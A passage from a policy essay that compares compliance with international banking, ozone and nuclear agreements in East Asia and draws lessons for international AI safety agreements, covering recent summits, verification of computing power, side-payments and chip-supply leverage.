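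Even this was not enough to detect everything. Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was secretly working for the CIA. Cheung recounts in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* that he left for the United States in January 1988, and American officials then made Taiwan shut the programme down. The Diplomat (2019) reports that Taiwan had wanted to be able to build a bomb within a few months, presumably too quickly for Washington or Beijing to stop it. Without an informant, inspectors might have learned of the final step towards a bomb too late.

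Taiwan's leaders had a great deal to lose by breaking their promise. They needed American weapons and support against China, and the island's power company needed American licences and fuel for its reactors. A 1978 American law also allowed Washington to suspend nuclear exports to a country that broke its commitments. But American protection was becoming less certain. The United States ended diplomatic relations in January 1979, and its defence treaty with Taiwan was about to expire. That month a senior Taiwanese official argued at a defence meeting that the island need not keep its promise "strictly and suffer".

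That remark helps to explain why Taiwan repeatedly broke its promises. American pressure stopped particular projects but did not remove the fear of China that had led to them. The United States renewed its show of protection for Korea in 1976, while Taiwan lost its formal guarantee. Taiwan kept its nuclear power stations after 1988, so ending the weapons programme did not leave its economy short of electricity.

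### When compliance became real

The cases are easier to compare if Japanese and Korean banking are separated, because they faced the same rules and behaved differently.

| | Could outsiders detect cheating? | Help for latecomers | Likely loss for cheating | Way to keep growing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks in Japan | Poorly | Little | Investors' trust | None that was cheap | Pretence |
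| Banks in Korea after 1997 | Poorly | IMF loans | IMF support and investors' trust | Public money for weak banks | Mostly real for several years |
| CFC-11 in China | Yes, after five years | Ten or more years and money | Fund payments and reputation | Other chemicals | Cheating, then a sharp fall |
| Korean weapons | Yes | Reactor loans | Reactors and American protection | Civilian nuclear power | Ended, with small later breaches |
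| Taiwanese weapons | Yes, repeatedly | Nuclear cooperation | Reactors and American protection | Civilian nuclear power | Ended after 15 years of promises |

Four conditions appear to have made honest compliance more attractive, each by changing one term in the formula for mock compliance. Outside detection raises p, the chance of discovery. The loss of markets, loans or protection raises L. Money and time lower c, the cost of complying, and so does a substitute that lets growth continue.

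Detection and punishment have to come together, because the expected loss from cheating is the chance of being caught (p) multiplied by the penalty (L). If a country would lose $1 billion if caught, but outsiders have only a 2 per cent chance of finding out, its expected loss is $20 million. If real compliance cost $50 million, the government would still only pretend to comply. Doubling the penalty would not change that, but raising the chance of detection to 10 per cent would. A subsidy of $40 million would also work, without better detection. The Montreal Protocol combined detection with subsidies, which may be why it survived a serious breach.

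Compliance in Korean banking improved even though outsiders still found it hard to judge loans, apparently because the crisis had convinced the government that weak banks threatened growth. A government that believes this needs much less outside monitoring. Taiwan's early enforcement of the Basel rules had a similar origin, but it weakened when domestic politics changed. Outside detection is therefore most valuable as a safeguard in case a government stops believing that compliance serves growth.

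Penalties also require someone willing to impose them. The United States could press Korea and Taiwan because it defended both and sold them reactors, and it had strong reasons of its own to stop them. No government had comparable power over China in 2018. China still closed the illegal CFC-11 plants, but it had little to gain from protecting a few foam makers. Stopping a breach by one of its most important industries would have been much harder.

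Agreements in three fields cannot prove a rule. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and these cases cover only a few. Both weapons cases combined detection with heavy penalties, so they can't show how well either works alone. Both also involved American allies under authoritarian rule, and Burr notes that Taiwan's leaders could give way without regard to public opinion. More useful evidence would come from an agreement that offered latecomers money and time but had no way to detect cheating, or from one with strict inspections and no substitute for what it banned.

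## What this implies for international AI safety agreements

Unlike the agreements on banking, ozone and nuclear weapons, most international promises about AI do not specify what governments must give up. Growth-first states have signed many of these promises since 2023 without having to slow any company down, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they would do under an agreement that required them to give something up.

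### Promises since Bletchley

In November 2023 Britain persuaded 28 countries and the European Union to sign the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government (2023) presented it as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. The signatories included the United States, China, Japan, Korea, India, Indonesia and Singapore. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) puts its length at about 1,300 words. The declaration placed no obligations on the signatories, but it led to some practical work, including a series of expert reports on the science of AI safety.

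Korea hosted the next summit in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration. China joined the ministers' talks but did not sign. The most demanding promise came from 16 companies, including Samsung and Naver of Korea and Zhipu of China. They agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Naver published its framework within weeks. Several others missed the February 2025 deadline and were not penalized.

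At that month's summit in Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, which China, India, Japan and Korea accepted. The United States did join the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which 91 countries and global organisations eventually signed (IANS, 2026). The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* lists Korea, Indonesia and Singapore among the signatories. Of the seven pillars described by The Week (2026), only "secure and trusted AI" is mainly about safety. The others cover subjects such as economic growth, science and access to AI resources. Fortune (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi as the focus moved from AI's dangers to development, which is what one would expect if many governments put growth first.

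| Promise | Who has joined | Binding duties on AI developers | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, China, India, Japan and Korea | None | Expert reports, further summits |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, including Japan and Korea | None, but 16 companies made voluntary commitments | Korean safety institute, some company frameworks |
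| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 91 countries and organisations, including the US, China, India and Korea | None | None known on safety |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | 29 countries, including China, Indonesia, Laos and Russia | None known | Organisation founded in Shanghai |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | The US and China | None | Announced, use unknown |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Not yet drafted | Draft standards promised for December 2026 |

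Taiwan has signed none of these, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, is one of the few bodies where it sits beside China. Stan (2026), in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*, reports that the forum's members held long talks on AI in 2026 and focused on safe deployment and responsible use.

### The institutes, Shanghai and Manchester

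Government safety institutes have done more than the declarations. Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore and the United States founded an international network of them in November 2024. China, India, Taiwan and Vietnam were not founders. Members have since tested models together, once in ten languages including Korean and Japanese. Testing in several languages is useful because researchers have built nearly all the science of evaluation in English, as Haggard and McKinney point out. But an institute that finds a dangerous model in these tests can't order a foreign developer to fix it.

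China has set up its own international AI body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Its stated aim is AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that it is outside the United Nations system, although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. China may come to use the organisation to share technology with poorer countries, and could then withhold that technology from members that ignore safety. So far it does not appear to have set any safety conditions of this kind.

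When Xi visited Washington in September, he and President Trump agreed that the two largest AI powers would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The next exchange was due by November, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government seems to have announced a separate round of the dialogue. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting does not describe a safety mechanism.

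In Shenzhen, the American president opposed global regulation of AI, while the Chinese president asked for coordination. This doesn't prove that China would accept stricter limits. Common rules would restrain the leading country more than the one behind, so a country that is behind has reason to ask for them whether or not it fears the technology. The two presidents reached one substantive understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the American treasury secretary's statement that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This costs neither economy anything, and nobody has explained how either side would check compliance.

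Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes the group will agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out the compact's four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

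Independent checking would demand the most from growth-first states. Korea has suspended routine inspections under its AI law, and Chinese standards allow outside assessments without requiring them. Reporting incidents would demand less, and Vietnam already requires it. Britain is in an awkward position because it will seek the international agreement before writing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). China, India, Indonesia, Japan and Korea belong to the G20, but Taiwan and Vietnam do not. The G20 works by consensus, so Trump's opposition alone could prevent a strong text. The Greek news site Enikos (2026), relaying a Politico report, names China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as further obstacles.

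### Why a small state goes ahead

A binding agreement would have to change what states gain from lax rules. Take a state with 0.5 per cent of world consumption. Lax AI rules would raise its consumption by 1 per cent for good, but would add 0.05 percentage points to the risk of a global catastrophe that kills everyone. These figures are invented to show how the incentives work. Let v, the number of years' consumption a person would give for a year of life, be 4 in this state and 5 for the world on average. Then

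state's gain = 1% of its consumption

state's expected loss = 0.05% × 4 = 0.2% of its consumption

The state goes ahead. The world's expected loss is 0.05% × 5 = 0.25 per cent of consumption, which is fifty times the state's gain of 0.5% × 1% = 0.005 per cent of world consumption.

The state takes the risk mainly because nearly everyone who might die lives elsewhere, not because its income is low. If it were as rich as the United States and had a v of 6, its expected loss would be 0.3 per cent, and it would still go ahead. It would need a v of 20 to stop voluntarily.

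Holding back costs the state 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of its consumption, or 0.004 per cent of the world's, so any larger payment would change its choice. If the world consumes $80 trillion a year, the state gains $4 billion a year from lax rules, while the rest of the world bears almost all of an expected loss worth $200 billion. A payment of $3.2 billion a year would be just enough to make the state indifferent.

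When the state being paid is small, a large country could profit even from paying the whole bill alone, which reduces the risk that each country waits for another to pay. For example, a country with a quarter of world consumption and a v of 6 would avoid an expected loss worth 0.075 per cent of world consumption, about 19 times the payment.

### Why the payment may not work

Nobody can measure the added risk of 0.05 points. If the state thinks the danger is imaginary, its price rises only from 0.8 to 1 per cent of its consumption. Doubt among the payers matters more, because the large country would no longer pay alone if it believed the added risk was a twentieth as big. Expert estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe differ by much more than a factor of 20. Governments can partly avoid this dispute by paying for measures that are useful under almost any estimate. For example, protecting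 a model's parameters from theft prevents ordinary cybercrime as well as rarer disasters.

The state could also take the money and keep its lax rules. If p is the chance that outsiders discover this, and a state that is caught loses only the payment t, then honesty is worthwhile when

t ≥ 0.8% ÷ p

| Chance of discovery | Payment needed, share of the state's consumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
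| 100% | 0.8% | $3.2 billion |
| 50% | 1.6% | $6.4 billion |
| 20% | 4% | $16 billion |
| 10% | 8% | $32 billion |

Even $32 billion is well below the expected loss of $200 billion, so on these numbers the bargain still has value when detection is poor. But poor detection makes the bargain much harder to defend to taxpayers, who would know that the recipient had a good chance of cheating undetected.

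Payments also reward threats, because a government that never intended to relax its rules might announce a plan to do so. The world's expected loss equals half of this state's consumption, so the state could in principle hold out for anything between 0.8 and 50 per cent of its consumption. Something like this happened under the Kyoto Protocol, when a climate scheme gave chemical plants, mostly in China and India, valuable credits for destroying a waste gas called HFC-23. Some plants seem to have produced more of the gas in order to destroy it, and the EU stopped accepting the credits in 2013. An AI fund could reduce the temptation by setting payments with a published formula based on compliance costs, and by using a baseline from before negotiations began.

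Paying a large state to hold back is much harder. If a state with 20 per cent of world consumption faced the same choice, it would want more than 0.16 per cent of world consumption, or $128 billion a year. It is hard to imagine the American Congress sending China that much to hold back its AI industry, or the reverse. Two powers of that size would have to offer each other restraint instead. Suppose each gains 1 per cent from lax rules and adds 0.15 percentage points to the risk, and v is 5 in both. Each decision to go ahead then makes both powers lose 0.75 per cent. The table shows the net result for one power.

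| | The other holds back | The other goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0 | −0.75% |
| It goes ahead | +0.25% | −0.5% |

The United States and China each do better by pressing ahead with AI, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. An agreement to hold back wouldn't require either to pay the other, but each would need to find out quickly if the other broke it, and to believe that the other was giving up something of similar value. American officials don't currently see the contest that way. The treasury secretary said on his return from Shenzhen that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

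### What an agreement could offer

The Montreal Protocol won over developing countries with money and ten extra years to comply. A ten-year delay would be far too long for AI, which changes within months, because the delay could outlast the danger it was meant to cover. An AI agreement could instead make a duty begin when a specified event occurs, such as a developer in the country training a model above an agreed threshold. Vietnam and India have no leading frontier developer, so accepting such a duty now would place almost no burden on them. The burden would become heavy only later, once they had a national champion that could lobby against the duty. The agreement would have to set the threshold itself, because a government that chose its own could set it too high for its companies to reach. Fixed delays are easier to accept for rules on risky uses of AI, such as models used in lending.

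Computing power would be the most attractive payment for a growth-first state, and the most dangerous, because the state could use the chips it received for its restraint to build the next dangerous model. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, $3.2 billion would buy 80,000 chips a year, eight times as many as Korea plans for its frontier project. Access to chips in someone else's data centre is safer, because the owner can cut it off. The US Commerce Department did something similar in November when it restricted China's use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Access to models can also be cut off, as long as the developer runs them on its own servers.

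Suppliers have to use this power predictably, which the US government did not do when it cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June. A state that can lose access even when it complies has little reason to comply and a strong reason to build its own models. An offer of access would therefore need written conditions and a promise that supply will continue while the state meets them.

Shared testing is the easiest place to begin. Small countries can't each afford a team able to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and they gain little by repeating each other's tests. Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute. An opinion article in Taiwan News proposes an arrangement for Taiwan, Japan and Korea. It describes their light rules as a collective action problem, in which each government fears losing its place as Asia's AI hub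 if it regulates first. The three would begin with a yearly meeting of officials through semi-official channels, then agree on common standards and a way to report serious incidents across borders, and build on bilateral projects.

The plan accounts for Taiwan's diplomatic position. Japan and Korea have no formal relations with Taiwan, and a public alliance would invite pressure from Beijing. Such pressure helped to stall the "Chip 4" group that the United States formed with the three in 2022. But each of the three probably fears other competitors more than it fears the other two. Korean developers are trying to catch up with American and Chinese ones, so a promise by Taipei will do little to reassure a Korean minister who worries about those rivals. Shared tests could still reduce the burden of safety for all three. Haggard and McKinney advise foreigners to present such proposals as a way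 to make Korean and Japanese AI exportable and trusted, because both governments would resist anything that looked like an outside limit on a national project.

Control over market access gives a government more power over foreign companies. If meeting a safety standard costs a developer $50 million a year, the developer will comply rather than leave a market where it earns more than that. In Korea, which has 51 million people, a profit of about a dollar per person would be enough. If ten countries accepted the same certificate, a developer that refused to comply would risk losing ten such markets, while one that complied would still pay for only one set of tests. A single country with unusual requirements has much less power, especially if it is small and poor.

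Countries could also apply the standard to states outside the agreement, as the ozone treaty did by banning trade in CFCs with non-members. That would reduce what a lax state gains by staying out, and might replace part of the payment. Governments would probably accuse one another of protectionism, and would sometimes be right, because a growth-first state could use safety certificates to protect its leading AI company from foreign models. A standard for products on sale would also not cover models that people download for free.

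### What outsiders could check

An AI agreement has no equivalent of the air samples that exposed illegal CFC-11. Satellite images can show a very large data centre, but not whether it is training a frontier model or serving millions of chatbot users. Smaller sites are easier to miss. If each of the 10,000 chips in Korea's planned project draws 3 kilowatts, including cooling, the project would need 30 megawatts. That is within the 50-megawatt limit that now applies to exemptions from power grid assessments for AI data centres outside the Seoul region, yet the chips could reach Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about four months. The grid assessment was never a safety check, but every exemption of this kind removes a record that an inspector could have used.

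Inspectors would need to count chips on site, compare the owner's records with electricity use, and test the finished models. Companies will worry about theft of trade secrets, and governments about spies. A compromise seems possible if inspectors see only totals, such as how many operations a cluster performed in a month, and not the model itself. Inspectors would then miss models that become dangerous through better methods instead of more computing power.

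An international fund should pay the inspectors, since China's air-monitoring companies became less reliable once the cities they monitored were paying them. Employees who report breaches may be at least as valuable as inspections. Taiwan's last nuclear programme ended because an informant inside it told the Americans. A treaty could require its members to protect AI workers who report a breach to inspectors in another country.

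Shared testing combined with market access looks like the most promising start, because neither requires rich countries to send money or chips to a competitor. Payments make more sense for poorer states that would host data centres or adopt AI quickly but could not afford inspectors.

### Chips and memory as leverage

Taiwan and Korea could in theory impose AI safety conditions on other countries. A modern AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough. Taiwan's plants make the most advanced processors. Korean firms, chiefly SK Hynix and Samsung, make the overwhelming majority of the memory used in frontier training, according to Haggard and McKinney, while Japanese firms dominate silicon wafers and some inspection equipment. If either Taiwan or Korea refused to supply developers that ignored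 a safety standard, those developers would struggle to expand.

Both would lose heavily from it. President Lee's growth plan rests partly on making Korea an irreplaceable supplier of memory, and the Korea Economic Institute reports that his office announced chip partnerships between American and Korean firms worth $950 billion over five years. That is $190 billion a year, roughly a tenth of Korea's yearly output, though not all of it is income for Korean firms. A supplier that interrupts deliveries for political reasons stops being irreplaceable, because its customers begin to pay for alternatives. Korea did so itself after Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking materials in 2019, when the Korean government spent heavily on domestic suppliers.

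Suppose that using this leverage cost Korea enough business to lower its consumption permanently by 1 per cent. With log utility and Korean incomes at 0.7 of the American level, v is about 5.6, so using the leverage would be worthwhile for Korea only if it lowered the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.18 percentage points (1/5.6). If the reduction were smaller, the rest of the world would have to compensate Korea for enforcing the rules, as it would compensate the small state for obeying them.

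Taiwan has even less freedom to act, because it depends on American protection and could hardly threaten American developers. Washington already uses these supply chains as leverage, through export controls that cover chips Taiwan makes with American technology. The treasury secretary said that Nvidia's H200, its second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own. He thought the Chinese were many years behind. If they catch up sooner, everyone with this leverage will have less of it.

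Providing information about chip shipments would cost the chipmakers much less than cutting off supply. They and their customers already know roughly how many AI chips leave the factories and who buys them. If Taiwan and Korea required large shipments to be registered with an international inspectorate, buyers would have only a modest reason to seek other suppliers, and inspectors would know where to start counting chips. The register would also make violations of every other promise in the agreement more likely to be discovered.

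### Would a deal between Washington and Beijing be enough?

If nearly all frontier risk comes from the United States and China, an agreement with 91 signatories is a distraction. American companies build the strongest models, and Chinese companies build the best open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Haggard and McKinney, who want more attention for Seoul and Tokyo, concede that Washington and Beijing still have the most influence over AI governance. Two governments can also bargain faster than ninety, and each can punish the other in ways that Vietnam or Korea can't. On this view, the most valuable result of 2026 is the incident channel, and officials should focus on making it work.

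People in third countries can run open-weight models without the original safeguards, which is the usual reply to this objection. But the Chinese or American government still has jurisdiction over the decision to publish those models, which partly supports the objection. If the two governments agreed to block the release of models above some level of danger, other countries would have fewer such models to control. Third countries matter more for models that are already public. A government that requires data centres to know their customers may catch a criminal group running a modified model, and one that requires incident reports may hear about it early.

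Data centres are a better argument for including other states. The new American restrictions cover overseas sites because Chinese companies rent computing power there. A limit on training that applied only inside China and the United States would push more training abroad. Growth-first governments compete for data centres, and having looser rules than China and the United States would help them attract more.

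Deployment also spreads the danger, because a bank or power company in Taiwan or India can give a foreign AI agent far more access to its systems than the developer would advise. Any resulting harm would cross borders if the agent could attack other networks or if many countries used the same faulty model.

Korea also plans to train its own frontier model from 2027. Korea, Japan and others may stay well behind the leaders and still build dangerous models, because the capability level at which a model becomes dangerous doesn't rise when the leaders improve. The objection that these countries are too far behind to matter is strongest for the next year or two and weakens as the technology gets cheaper.

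The United States and China should therefore probably begin without waiting for other countries, particularly on incidents and on the release of the most dangerous models. But if they agree to limit training, they will need the countries that host their data centres to join from the start. The more training the two powers give up, the more a third country could earn by hosting it, and the more it would have to be paid to refuse.
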